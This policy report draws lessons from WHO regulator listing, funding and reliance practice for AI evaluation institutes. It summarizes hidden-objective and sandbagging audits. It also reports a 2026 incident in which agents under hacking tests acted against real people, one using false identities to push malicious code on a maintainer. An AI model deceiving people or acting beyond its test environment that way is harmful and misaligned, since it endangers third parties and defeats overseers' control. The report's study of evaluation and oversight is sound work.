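To address the gap between structure and results, the WHO evaluates the performance of regulators that want others to rely on them and publishes a list of those that pass, called WHO-Listed Authorities. In 2019, Health Policy Watch's *WHO Benchmarking Tool Made "More Transparent" In Evaluating Regulatory Authorities* reported that the WHO planned to list regulators that reached level 3 or 4 on the GBT. Now they must also pass the performance evaluation, which has a separate 272-page manual.

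The list replaces an older category, the "stringent regulatory authority". A regulator qualified if, before October 23, 2015, it was a member or observer of an international body for harmonizing drug standards, or had a binding recognition agreement with a member. *WHO-listed authorities (WLA) framework* (Broojerdi, Salvati and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the complaints about this category: it admitted no new members, most of the countries in it were rich, and it covered every function and product without any evaluation of how well the regulator handled each. The new list names the products and functions for which the WHO has evaluated each regulator.

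Benchmarking mainly establishes that a regulator has a procedure and follows it regularly. Performance evaluators examine the work itself more closely by reading the regulator's assessments of particular applications, accompanying inspectors, and visiting the field to see how side-effect reporting works in practice. The pass mark is also stricter. A regulator can reach level 3 of the GBT with a few items unfinished, but to have a function listed, it must have every level 3 item and certain level 4 items fully in place, along with every item in the GBT's overall section.

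Indonesia's evaluation gives an idea of how much the WHO observes. The country's regulator, BPOM, applied in March 2024 and scored itself, and the WHO reviewed the scores remotely. For drug approval, the WHO chose which vaccine applications to examine, so BPOM could not offer only its best work. BPOM then assessed its own handling of those applications and uploaded the evidence for the WHO to check. Evaluators visited Indonesia from August 7 to 13, 2025, to watch staff monitor side effects and inspect a clinical trial.

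The WHO waived two other checks. It did not observe factory inspections because BPOM belongs to the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme, an association of inspectorates that assesses applicants before admitting them. It did not test BPOM's vaccine laboratory because it already pays that laboratory to test vaccines. In December 2025, an advisory group recommended listing BPOM for vaccines in five functions: approval, licensing of establishments, inspection of factories and distributors, laboratory testing, and batch release.

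Surprisingly, the list of functions includes neither of the activities that evaluators went to Indonesia to observe. The WHO did not explain this in its report. For the functions it did list, it relied on documents, application files and the checks behind the two waivers. The waivers are defensible because both rest on real scrutiny of BPOM's work. But a foreign regulator that hears "performance evaluation" may assume that evaluators observed more of that work directly than they did.

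### Who is on the list

The list had grown to 41 authorities from 39 countries by December 2025, according to the WHO (2025). The latest additions were Australia's regulator, whose listing completed the transfer of the former stringent authorities, and Indonesia's, the first stand-alone regulator from a middle-income country to be listed. An earlier version of the list shows that European regulators joined the list together in May 2024 and share a single published summary. Their listing is due for renewal in June 2029, and the WHO's *Operational guidance* also provides for earlier re-evaluation and for removal.

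A regulator can take one of three routes through the WHO's evaluation, depending on how much evidence about it already exists. Rogerio Gaspar, who heads the WHO department responsible, told Devex in 2022 that the process might be a "light audit" for some stringent authorities. This saves effort, and few people doubt that the Swiss or Australian regulator is competent. But it also means that the evaluation has been most demanding for newcomers, and that the old "stringent" category still influences how closely the WHO examines a regulator.

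The WHO relied on membership again when it extended the system to medical devices. Its first interim list, dated July 1, 2026, names 12 authorities: Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, a European network covering 30 countries, Japan, Russia, Singapore, South Korea, Switzerland, the UK and the United States. *WHO announces first global list of medical device regulators* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes them as having demonstrated effective oversight. According to its notes, however, the list combines the regulators that the WHO's prequalification program already recognized with those on the management committee of an international regulators' forum (WHO, 2026). Performance evaluations are to follow, and the interim status will last until five years after the WHO publishes guidance for those evaluations. Until then, a buyer should treat the list as a record of which regulators are established.

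Nobody has yet shown that listed authorities make better decisions than others, or that relying on them gets good medicines to patients sooner. Broojerdi and colleagues interviewed 27 people from 14 organizations. The interviewees praised the framework's transparency and expected it to widen access, but also mentioned its complexity and its demands on staff. The researchers all worked for the WHO department that runs the program, and the WHO or the participants' own employers chose the interviewees. The study describes what insiders hoped the list would do when it was still too new for anyone to measure its results.

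### Performance tests for AI evaluators

An AI evaluation body is easier to test than a drug regulator in at least one respect. An assessor can safely give evaluators a model built with a known flaw to see whether they find it, but could not put poisoned syrup in pharmacies to test a regulator. Three kinds of test seem practical.

In a blind re-test, a second team evaluates a model that the body has already tested, without seeing the first result. Both teams need the same version of the model, the same question and similar access, but the second team chooses its own prompts and tools. If the second team gets the model to perform much better, the first team probably elicited its abilities poorly. Comparing the teams' conclusions matters most, since their scores can differ by a few points and still lead them to give a minister the same advice.

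The assessor has to allow for chance. Suppose a model succeeds 30 percent of the time, and each team makes 100 independent attempts. In 95 out of 100 such comparisons, the teams' results would differ by no more than about 13 percentage points through chance alone. With 1,000 attempts each, the figure falls to about 4 points. For long tasks that take an agent hours, 1,000 attempts may cost too much, so the assessor would have to read the logs as well as compare the scores.

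Institutes have run joint tests to improve their methods, and everyone involved knew about the comparison. A blind re-test to grade one institute's finished work would be new. A government could start with open-weight models, because the team repeating the test would not need a developer's permission and the model would not change between tests.

The second kind of test uses a model with a planted flaw or ability, and researchers have already tried it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the goal, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. A public body that fails such a test may therefore lack access rather than skill.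 To find out which, an assessor should run the test with the body's normal access and then again with more.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, also 2025) describes a version that UK AISI tried on its own researchers. Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse on a test than one can. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Tests that relied only on the models' answers failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Further training on a single correct example brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so relying on it would raise false alarms.

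This was a frank result for an institute to publish, and it is more informative than any written protocol. But it came from research on methods, not a regular check on the institute's work. A regular check would mix altered and unaltered models, because a team that calls every model suspicious will never miss an altered one. With ten models, a team that flipped a coin for each would get at least nine right only about 1 percent of the time, so even a small test can distinguish skill from guessing. However, a planted ability may be easier or harder to find than one that arises in ordinary training. The assessor should also vary how it hides abilities, or evaluators will learn to recognize the method.

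The third kind of test compares what the body reported before release with what people discovered afterwards. A good precedent from medicine is a 2017 study by Downing, Shah and colleagues, which followed 222 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. For 71 of the drugs, or 32 percent, the FDA later issued a serious safety warning or the company withdrew the product. These events were more common among drugs that the agency had approved close to its deadline. This finding is relevant to AI evaluators, who sometimes have less than a week with a model.

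To be scored in this way, an AI evaluation body would have to make specific statements before release, for instance that its testers could not get past a model's safeguards on biological weapons in 40 hours. If outsiders got past them in the first week, that would count as a miss, unless they needed a tool that did not exist during the testing. Someone other than the evaluators should make that judgment and should also count false alarms, since a body that always predicts disaster would otherwise look accurate. Where secrecy prevents publication, the body could deposit its findings with a national auditor on the day it completes them.

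No AI evaluation body appears to have published a systematic record of this kind. Collecting enough cases would take a year or two, but a body could start with its next evaluation, and would need little money and no new legal powers. It should also agree at the outset to let outside researchers study the results, to avoid the problem in medicine, where the scores exist but few people can check them against outcomes.

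If governments later create a list of trusted AI evaluators, it could name the tasks on which each body has passed a recent test, so that an institute might qualify to evaluate hacking but not yet biology. Membership of the international network would be a poor reason to waive a test, because the network does not examine applicants' work before admitting them. Governments will still be tempted to admit the established institutes automatically, as the WHO did with its interim list for devices.

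## Paying for staff, computing power and secure test facilities

An assessment gives a regulator a list of gaps, which its government has to pay to close. The institutional development plan estimates what each step will cost. For example, one level 1 sub-indicator requires legal provisions for approving medicines outside the usual procedure in an emergency. A country without such provisions gets a recommendation to draft them, and the plan includes the cost of the lawyers, the meetings and any outside advice.

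### What it costs to close the gaps

*Identifying and costing common gaps in Central and West Africa pharmaceutical regulation* (Alfonso, N'Jambong et al., 2024) estimates the cost of carrying out ten regulators' plans, five from each region. With the WHO's help, the regulators had scored themselves between February 2020 and October 2021 on the 196 sub-indicators for medicines at levels 1 to 3. All ten were at level 1 or 2. Their plans contained 1,603 recommendations, and the researchers priced each one using a method from earlier WHO assessments. The total came to $60 million, or about $37,000 per recommendation.

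Equipment, recruitment and buildings accounted for $40 million of this. The other $20 million would pay for things like workshops, outside experts, training, information systems, and drafting laws and procedures.

The regulators had many of the same weaknesses. For 152 of the 196 sub-indicators, at least half of the regulators had yet to reach full implementation. Closing these common gaps would cost $53 million, or $16 million without equipment, recruitment and buildings. Alfonso and colleagues argue that neighboring countries should close such gaps together. For example, ten countries that all need a procedure for recalling medicines could develop it at one regional workshop instead of ten national ones. The researchers then narrowed the list to 33 sub-indicators, which would cost $3.3 million. These cover quality management, good regulatory practice, preparedness for emergencies, and control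 of substandard and falsified medicines.

These figures could easily lead a finance minister to underestimate the cost of reaching level 3. Alfonso and colleagues write that $20 million would help bring all ten countries to that level, but the sum excludes the equipment, staff and buildings that they agree are necessary. The $3.3 million option would address only ten of the 34 common gaps at levels 1 and 2, and a country must close all its gaps at those levels to reach level 3.

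Even the $60 million is too low, because the costs of equipment, recruitment and buildings were missing for eight of the ten countries. The $40 million for these items apparently comes from the other two. If each of the eight needed half as much as those two did on average, the total would be about $140 million. The estimates also exclude the cost of running the plans, and nobody has compared them with what the countries later spent.

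An AI evaluation body would probably also have some gaps that are cheap to fill and others that are expensive. It can write a protocol or a conflict-of-interest policy in a few weeks, but engineers, computers and a secure network cost money every year. If a government pays only for the cheap items, the body will look complete on paper but be unable to do the work, which is the problem Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock describe.

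### State budgets and company fees

Drug regulators get money from taxpayers, the companies they regulate, or donors, and most combine at least two of these. Until 1992, the FDA relied on Congress to pay for drug reviews. This kept the companies' money out of the agency, but the FDA had too few reviewers and applications piled up. That year, the Prescription Drug User Fee Act let the FDA charge companies and hire more staff. In return, the agency accepted deadlines. It now aims to decide on 90 percent of standard applications for new drugs within ten months of accepting them for review, and on priority applications within six.

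In the 2026 fiscal year, a company paid the FDA about $4.7 million to submit a drug application that included clinical data, plus an annual fee for each approved product. Demasi (2022) reported in the BMJ article *From FDA to MHRA* that industry fees covered 65 percent of the FDA's spending on human drugs. The share was about half in Canada, 86 percent in the UK, 89 percent at the European Medicines Agency and 96 percent in Australia.

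User fees sped up drug reviews. The US General Accounting Office (2002) found in *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities* that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. The share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons barely changed, at 3.1 percent in the eight years before the fees and 3.5 percent in the eight years after.

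Critics say the fees also affect the FDA's judgment. Congress must renew the law every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its goals with the industry. An agency that depends on this money has a reason to keep the companies satisfied. Defenders reply that a company pays whether the FDA approves its drug or not, so the agency earns nothing extra by approving any single drug.

The best evidence of harm concerns the deadlines. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that the FDA approved many drugs just before the deadline, and that these drugs were more likely to run into safety problems later. After FDA staff disputed the data, the researchers corrected the data but stood by their conclusion. Downing, Shah and colleagues later found the same pattern. Difficult applications may take longer and carry more risk, so neither study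 proves that haste caused the problems. If haste did cause them, a government could avoid such problems by charging fees without promising a decision by a fixed date.

For AI, a fee for each test would be a mistake wherever testing is voluntary, because it would give developers a reason to submit fewer models. A levy that every large developer must pay, whether or not it submits a model, would avoid this. The EU's Digital Services Act sets a precedent by charging very large online platforms up to 0.05 percent of their worldwide annual net income to pay for their supervision.

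However, hundreds of companies pay the FDA's fees, while a few developers would pay most of an AI levy. Each of those developers would have more influence over the evaluator's budget than any drug company has over the FDA's. The law should therefore fix the levy's rate for several years and send the money to the treasury or a common fund, so that developers have no opportunity to negotiate funding with the evaluators.

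Voluntary contributions from companies lack these protections, and the UK is about to accept large ones. In October 2026 the government promised £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab. OpenAI and Anthropic will together provide up to £200 million in resources for it, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). The lab is separate from UK AISI, but the same government tests both companies' models. If the companies can reduce their support when they dislike a finding, the lab will be more exposed to pressure than a regulator funded by compulsory fees.

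### When a donor leaves

Donors have paid for much of the work to strengthen regulators in poorer countries. Alfonso and colleagues report that World Bank support for the African program to harmonize medicines regulation grew from $12.5 million to about $35 million over a decade. Even the larger sum is less than their low estimate for ten countries, though the program serves most of the continent.

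The US Agency for International Development (USAID) was another major funder. Its main program on medicine quality, Promoting the Quality of Medicines Plus, began in 2019 with up to $160 million over five years. The US Pharmacopeia, a nonprofit that sets standards for medicines, ran the program. It helped regulators review and inspect products, and helped national laboratories earn international accreditation.

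The program ended in 2025 as the US government dismantled USAID. President Trump ordered a pause in foreign aid on January 20. On March 10, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced the cancellation of 83 percent of USAID's programs, and on July 1 the agency stopped running foreign aid. The United States also began to withdraw from the WHO, which cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by 21 percent, to $4.2 billion. Countries thus lost a source of money for closing gaps in their drug regulation while the WHO, which assesses their regulators, was shrinking.

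The cuts' effect on patients is hard to measure, because a laboratory that runs out of chemicals or spare parts finds fewer bad medicines even as patients become less protected. Ethiopia and Mozambique both reached level 3 on the WHO's scale after the cuts, but development plans take years to carry out, so both countries probably did much of the work while the money was still coming in. The reassessments due over the next few years will be a better test of how the cuts affected regulators.

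Donor money is safest when it pays for things that last after the donor leaves, such as a new law or a first set of equipment. Salaries, software licenses and laboratory supplies are riskier, because the work stops when the donor stops paying. An AI institute makes few one-time purchases that last. Its computers go out of date within a few years, and it pays for cloud computing and model queries as it uses them. A government that starts an institute with a foundation's grant should therefore commit at the start to taking over the salaries by a given date.

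### Keeping the people who can do the work

Development plans usually call for training, but it is also the easiest investment to lose, because trained staff can leave. A regulator that trains an inspector in factory standards makes that person more valuable to drug factories. If the factories pay twice as much, the regulator may be training the industry's staff at public expense. It can ask trainees to stay for a fixed period or repay the cost, but if the pay gap remains, this only delays their departure. The regulator loses less when someone leaves if it trains people in pairs, has them write down what they learn and lets them teach others.

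Small countries can also share specialists. Alfonso and colleagues point to the Caribbean Community, whose small member states pool their regulatory work because few could staff a full agency alone. A shared expert gets enough cases to stay in practice, unlike someone who reviews two vaccine applications a year. But several countries may need the same person in the same week, most likely during an emergency.

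AI evaluation bodies compete for staff with some of the best-paying employers in the world. To help it compete, UK AISI supplements civil service salaries with a "technical talent allowance". Its job advertisements in 2025 offered technical staff between £65,000 and £145,000 a year. At the top of that range, £68,770 was salary and the rest was the allowance. Developers pay their senior researchers far more, but the allowance makes public service affordable for people who want to do it.

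The EU AI Office has less freedom to set pay. It recruited its first technology specialists in 2024 as contract agents, on temporary contracts and the EU's ordinary pay scale. In the United States, the General Schedule, which covers most federal professionals, capped salaries at $195,200 in 2025.

AI institutes also exchange people and knowledge. The UK and US institutes agreed in 2024 to test models together and exchange experts, and UK AISI agreed with its Australian counterpart in May 2026 to collaborate on evaluation practices and share research. A six-month secondment to a larger institute would probably teach a new evaluator more than a series of workshops, and the home institute could make the secondment conditional on the evaluator returning to their job.

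### What AI evaluation bodies have to spend

Among these bodies, UK AISI has by far the largest publicly known budget. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported in June 2025 that the government had set aside £240 million for it within a £2 billion AI plan. The plan runs from 2026–27 to 2029–30, according to Highways Magazine, so UK AISI's share is £60 million a year, or about $80 million. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which did not say what period the money would cover. If spread over the same four years, it would bring the annual budget to £90 million.

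The institute had about 30 technical researchers in May 2024. By July 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 models, according to the annual report of its parent department, DSIT (2026). Before the October increase, the budget worked out to roughly £600,000 per technical employee. This is several times a salary because the budget also covers computing, research grants, security and other staff.

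CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth as much as UK AISI, according to an Associated Press investigation published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). At UK AISI's ratio of funding to technical staff, that would support about 12 technical staff. The comparison is rough, since CAISSI belongs to a larger standards agency and may share some of its services. Still, the United States has the most advanced AI developers but gives its evaluators one of the smaller budgets. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISSI more money. The center has also lost staff and has no permanent director, and a larger budget alone would not solve either problem.

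The EU AI Office reported in 2025 that it had more than 125 staff. That figure is not directly comparable with UK AISI's, because it includes lawyers, economists and policy officials, and the office has to administer the whole AI Act. The office contracts out part of the technical work. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million, in six lots, to help evaluate risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Contractors can start sooner than new officials, but much of what they learn leaves with them when the contract ends.

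Smaller institutes have budgets closer to CAISI's. When Canada opened its institute in November 2024, it announced C$50 million over five years, or C$10 million (about US$7 million) a year. Part of this pays for university research rather than the institute's own staff. In late 2025, Australia announced A$29.9 million for its institute.

Computing power is harder to compare because institutes often use machines that belong to someone else. UK AISI has priority access to the national AI Research Resource, which includes the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, so its budget doesn't reflect all the computing power it can use. An institute needs specialized chips to run or retrain an open-weight model, but not to test a closed model through the developer's interface.

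The cost of queries is also growing. UK AISI has published evidence that evaluators must let recent models use many tokens, the units of text a model processes, to see what they can do in hacking tests. When it raised the limit on computing per task, the models solved harder tasks. An institute that stops a test early to save money may therefore report that a dangerous model is safe. UK AISI has released a tool called optstop that saves money by ending tests whose results are already precise and continuing those that are still uncertain.

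### The July 2026 incident and the cost of security

UK AISI's experience with Mythos 5 shows why a budget for evaluation has to include security. In July 2026, its evaluators were comparing two simulated computer networks on which AI agents try to solve hacking problems. They ran seven models a total of 122 times. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found that in ten of these runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organizations on the internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

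In the most serious case, an agent used false identities to try to persuade the volunteer who maintained a public software project to accept malicious code, but the volunteer refused. UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

UK AISI had left internet access on to give the agents the tools a human attacker has, so they did not have to break out of their test environment. Some runs also contained a setup error that made the problem appear unsolvable within the rules. The error doesn't fully explain the behavior, because agents sometimes acted the same way when they had everything they needed.

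The activity began on July 25, but nobody noticed until July 28, when the security team saw unusual data leaving a test system. Staff then stopped all the runs within about an hour. The institute took three days to notice because it relied on general security monitoring and had nothing designed to watch an evaluation as it ran. It had also had a warning in April, when it reported that an agent inside one of its test environments had worked out which organization was running it and inferred the identity of a human operator, despite precautions.

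UK AISI made the incident public on August 4, according to Cyber Daily, and paused its riskiest hacking evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on October 1, announced that most evaluation work could resume that week. By then, the institute had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring evaluations in real time and changed how it designs tests. Several of its teams worked on these changes, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity agency.

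UK AISI, the best-funded institute of its kind, went about two months without its riskiest hacking tests while developers released several new models. An institute with 15 technical staff could not have spared several teams for the repairs and might have had to stop testing altogether. It would also have had more trouble noticing the problem, which UK AISI found only because it had a security team separate from its evaluators.

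A small institute has cheaper ways to test agents safely. It can run them on a network with no internet connection and supply the tools they need in advance, though this makes the test less realistic. For tests that need a connection, it can allow access only to listed addresses and have someone on duty with the authority to stop the run. If it can't afford to have someone on duty at night, it should not run such tests overnight.

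### A budget for a small institute

The estimate below is for an institute with 15 technical staff. The pay figures come from UK AISI's job advertisements, and the contract price comes from the EU's tender. The other figures are assumptions that a government should replace with local quotes.

| Item | Basis | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 15 technical staff | £105,000 each, the middle of UK AISI's range | £1.58 million |
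| 5 security, legal and administrative staff | £70,000 each (assumed) | £0.35 million |
| Pensions and payroll taxes | One-third of pay (assumed) | £0.64 million |
| 16 rented AI chips | £2 per chip per hour, all year (assumed) | £0.28 million |
| Queries to closed models | 10,000 long agent runs at £75 each (assumed) | £0.75 million |
| One specialist contract | €1.5 million, the average EU lot, spread over three years | £0.43 million |
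| Isolated network, monitoring and premises | Assumed | £0.50 million |
| Reserve | 20 percent of the above | £0.91 million |
| Total | | £5.4 million |

That is about $7 million, close to what Canada has budgeted and less than CAISSI gets. Staff account for more than half of the spending before the reserve, so the total depends mostly on local pay. The query budget is the least certain item. It would cover ten evaluations of 1,000 runs each at £75 a run. If a run cost £300, queries would cost £3 million, more than all the staff.

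With this budget, the institute could test open-weight models and the AI products its government buys. It could check how well safeguards work in the national language, which a foreign institute has little reason to do. It could also read other institutes' reports critically enough to advise a minister, and could probably evaluate one unreleased model at a time if the developer agreed.

A small institute with 16 chips and five support staff could not afford a biology laboratory or large studies with human subjects. It would also have far too few chips to retrain the largest open-weight models and too few support staff to watch tests around the clock. For this work it would have to share facilities with a larger institute or a neighboring country, or borrow them from a university or its government's cybersecurity agency.

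A new institute can get much of its software for free. UK AISI has published Inspect, its system for running evaluations, along with tools for isolating agents and for reading the records of their work. The institute's director reported in *Our 2025 year in review* that governments, companies and academics around the world were using them (Beaumont, 2025). In June 2026, UK AISI released more of its research software in an Engineering Playbook. A new institute that starts with these tools can spend its first year running tests instead of building the software to run them, and its results will be easier to compare with those of other Inspect users.

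Shared software also has drawbacks. If every institute uses the same tool, an error in it can affect all their results in the same way, and readers may put too much trust in their agreement. Institutes also depend on UK AISI to maintain the tools. Because the code is public, others could take it over if British priorities changed, but only if they employ engineers who understand it. At least one of the 15 technical staff should therefore contribute regularly to the shared code, even though this work doesn't produce any of the institute's own evaluations.

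## Relying on another body's evaluation

An institute with 15 technical staff can test only a few of the models that people in its country use. For the others, it can read what larger institutes have found. Drug regulators do this routinely, and they have had to work out how to use another authority's report while still making the decision themselves.

### From sharing the work to accepting the decision

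In its Good Reliance Practices, the WHO (2021) defines reliance as an authority giving "significant weight" to another body's assessment when making its own decision. The authority remains responsible for that decision. If it approves a medicine based on a Swiss regulator's report and the medicine harms patients, it has to answer for the approval.

Reliance can leave an authority with a lot of work or almost none. The main forms, starting with the most work, are:

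- work-sharing, in which several authorities divide up one application, or one of them reviews it and the others discuss the result
- abridged review, in which an authority reads the reference authority's reports and examines only parts of the company's data
- confirmation that the foreign findings apply locally, for instance that the medicine keeps in a hotter climate
- verification, in which the authority checks only that the product is the same one
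- recognition, in which the authority accepts the foreign decision without any further assessment, usually under a binding legal rule

A country can recognize another's decisions unilaterally. Mutual recognition takes much longer to set up because each side must first examine the other's system.

The WHO wants authorities to check that the product is the same one the other authority assessed, whichever form of reliance they use. It also recommends relying on an original assessment rather than on a decision that relied on another authority's assessment. Otherwise five countries could appear to agree about a medicine that only one of them had examined.

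### One medicine through the WHO's procedure

The WHO's Collaborative Registration Procedure, which it piloted in 2012, covers medicines and vaccines that the organization has itself prequalified for purchase by UN agencies. A company that wants to sell such a medicine in, say, Zambia still needs Zambia's approval. According to the WHO (2016) rules and WHO's *Collaborative Registration Procedure for prequalified medicines and vaccines*, the process works as follows:

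1. The company sends Zambia's regulator the same technical dossier that the WHO approved, declares any differences and pays the usual fee.
2. It signs a form that allows the WHO to share its reports with that regulator.
3. The regulator agrees to use the procedure for this medicine.
4. The WHO puts its full assessment, its factory inspection reports and any laboratory results on a restricted website. Normally no more than three officials can log in, and they may share the documents only with colleagues who need them and have accepted the same duty of confidentiality.
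5. The regulator checks that the product is the same and concentrates on matters specific to the country, such as how long the medicine keeps in the local climate.
6. It decides within 90 days, and normally within 60. It then has 30 days to tell the WHO, with reasons if it has reached a different conclusion.

The sameness test in step 5 covers the dossier, the manufacturing chain and processes, the specifications of the ingredient and the finished product, and the essential information for patients. The brand name may differ. The 90 days start only when the regulator has both a valid application and the WHO's reports, and they exclude time spent waiting for the company's answers, so patients may wait longer than 90 days.

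Rethink Priorities' *An overview of WHO Prequalification* reports a median approval time of 90 days, compared with about two years by the ordinary route. Results vary widely between countries, though. *Evaluation of the review models and approval timelines of authorities* compares East African regulators' average times for generic medicines.

| Country and year | Full review | Medicines prequalified by the WHO |
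|---|---|---|
| Uganda, 2023 | 284 days | 65 days |
| Kenya, 2021 | 739 days | 341 days |
| Rwanda, 2022 | 1,035 days | 484 days |
| Tanzania, 2023 | 85 days | 79 days |

Uganda stayed between 54 and 65 days for four years in a row. Rwanda's figure for each of the other three years is exactly 90 days, which looks more like the target than a measurement. Tanzania saved only six days because its full review had become fast. Reliance saves the most time where an authority's own review is slow, though it may still save a fast authority work.

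A related procedure covers medicines that a well-established regulator, such as the European Medicines Agency (EMA), has already assessed. *Facilitated Regulatory Pathways through Reliance* (Roldão Santos, 2025) reports yearly median approval times of 76 to 131 working days, including the time companies took to answer questions. The HIV drug lenacapavir took much less time, with Zambia approving it in 12 working days, on November 4, 2025, and Zimbabwe in 18. But South Africa approved the drug at the end of October, a few days before Zambia, because it had started its own review in March while the EMA was still working. Relying on the EMA saved Zambia months of work, but Zambia could not start until the EMA had finished.

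### The British procedure

The UK's drug regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), opened its International Recognition Procedure in January 2024. The procedure accepts decisions by regulators in the EU and associated European countries, the United States, Japan, Canada, Australia, Switzerland and Singapore. It is closer to abridged review than to recognition, because the MHRA still makes a targeted assessment and can refuse the medicine.

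MHRA's *International Recognition Procedure*, guidance from September 2025, provides two routes. Route A takes 60 days and is for straightforward cases in which a reference regulator approved the medicine within the past two years and the manufacturing process is the same. Route B takes 110 days and accepts approvals up to ten years old. A medicine goes to Route B if any of more than 20 complications applies, such as a new type of active substance or a factory that the reference regulator did not assess.

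The company must provide every available version of the reference regulator's assessment report and list any differences between the dossier it gave that regulator and the one it gives the MHRA. It must also disclose whether any other reference regulator has refused the medicine, which makes it harder for the company to show the MHRA only the most favorable opinion. The MHRA does not accept a foreign approval that was itself based on another regulator's assessment.

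MHRA (2026) reports that in September 2026 the median time was 60 days on Route A and 109 on Route B, and that it had decided 96 percent of cases on time since April. Staff evidently use nearly all the time they have. The ordinary national route took a median of 200 days for established medicines but only 86 for new active substances, faster than Route B. One month's median may be based on very few cases, but this comparison again suggests that reliance saves little time when the authority's own review is fast.

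Companies may also wait longer than these figures imply. *A Review of the UK's International Recognition Procedure*, by Wang, Zhang and Uddin, uses data on the 456 applications decided by May 2025. New active substances on Route B took 184 days on average, which equals the 110-day timetable plus the longest permitted pause for the company's answers and two weeks for checking the paperwork. The sample included only 14 such substances, three of which reached the UK before the EU.

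### ZaZiBoNa

Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia started sharing reviews in 2013 through a scheme called ZaZiBoNa, which now involves all 16 members of the Southern African Development Community. A company submits the same application to at least two of the active countries and pays each of them. One country reviews the application, a second checks the review, and assessors from all the active countries discuss it at a quarterly meeting and make a recommendation. Each country then makes its own decision.

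*Evaluating the Success of ZaZiBoNa* (Sithole, Mahlangu and colleagues, 2020) reports that the scheme had considered 289 products by October 2019, nearly all of them generics. Of the 203 it had finished with, 56 percent received a positive recommendation, 20 percent received a negative one, and companies withdrew the rest. The median time to a recommendation met the nine-month target in every year except 2018, when it was 18 months. These figures exclude any time a country takes before the joint assessment and after the recommendation.

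This omission may explain the results of *Regulatory Authority Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the ZaZiBoNa Collaborative* (Sithole, Mahlangu and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the nine active regulators. All nine said that the scheme had improved their assessors' skills, but only two thought that it led to faster approval. The lead researchers had worked at the Zimbabwean regulator that coordinates the scheme, and the regulators were rating their own work, so the poor result on speed is more convincing than the praise. ZaZiBoNa has apparently done more to train assessors than to get medicines to patients sooner. The training is still useful to an agency like Namibia's, which had eight assessors.

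### How reliance goes wrong

The product under review may differ from the one the reference authority assessed. South Africa's regulator, SAHPRA, had this problem while clearing a backlog of about 16,000 applications. Danks, Semete-Makokotlela and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the impact of reliance on the regulatory performance*, found that some companies had included product changes that the reference regulator had not yet approved, and reviewers then had to chase the missing documents. Five of the nine ZaZiBoNa regulators likewise complained that manufacturers sent different dossiers to different countries. By contrast, in a survey of 42 companies by Colmagne Poulard, Ausborn and colleagues (2025), in *Reliance into Action*, 44 percent named overly strict interpretations of what counts as the same product as a hurdle.

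Regulators have trouble getting each other's full reports. Companies gave SAHPRA more than 130 letters authorizing it to ask foreign regulators for their reports, but it received fewer than five unredacted reports that way. Only 20 to 30 percent of the applications in the backlog project came with the reports needed for an abridged review. *Strengthening the Use of International Collaborative Regulatory Assessments and Regulatory Alignment* notes that unredacted American reports and translated Japanese ones are hard to obtain, so most countries rely on the EMA. A regulator may therefore choose a reference authority because its reports are available, even if it trusts another authority's judgment more.

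Abridged review saved time where SAHPRA could use it. The median approval time for new medicines was 446 days with abridged review and 619 days with full review. The applicants may account for some of the difference. Reviewers said that well-established companies were more likely to supply complete reports, and those companies probably also write better applications. Reliance saved more time on factory inspections, which took about six months, while checking another authority's inspection took two to three hours. But *Regulatory registration timelines of generic medicines in South Africa* found that reliance did not reduce the generics backlog as SAHPRA had expected. Danks and colleagues, several of whom worked for SAHPRA, report that it had cleared the inherited backlog by the end of 2022, but that it used extra staff and money as well as reliance.

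Officials may also redo the evaluation they meant to rely on. SAHPRA's clinical reviewers had the foreign assessments of 50 new medicines, but for 37 of them they approved a different list of patients who should not take the drug. One label had 13 such warnings that the European label lacked. Danks and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to caution and distrust, though they acknowledge that some changes may reflect the South African population. An authority has to depart from the foreign report sometimes if it is to exercise its own judgment, but if its reviewers reopen most questions, it is in effect paying for a full review.

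Regulators are sometimes right to reopen a question that another body has settled, because a medicine can work differently in another country. A rotavirus vaccine prevented about 85 percent of severe rotavirus illness in a large trial in Latin America. *Effect of Human Rotavirus Vaccine on Severe Diarrhea in African Infants* (Madhi et al., 2010) found that it prevented 77 percent in South Africa and 49 percent in Malawi. The vaccine was still well worth using in Malawi, where the disease killed many children, but a health ministry that relied on the Latin American figure would have greatly overestimated its benefit there.

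The last danger is that a country that always borrows assessments never learns to make its own. The WHO warns against this but cites no case, and the limited evidence from medicine points the other way. New assessors at SAHPRA said they learned from reading foreign reports, as ZaZiBoNa's members did from reviewing together. But both groups were still doing part of the work themselves. The danger is clearer in finance. Before the 2008 crisis, many rules required banks and investors to use the ratings of private credit agencies. The Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2013), which coordinates financial regulation internationally, concluded that these rules gave the ratings an apparent "seal of approval" and weakened firms' incentive to assess credit risk themselves.

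### Is it the same model?

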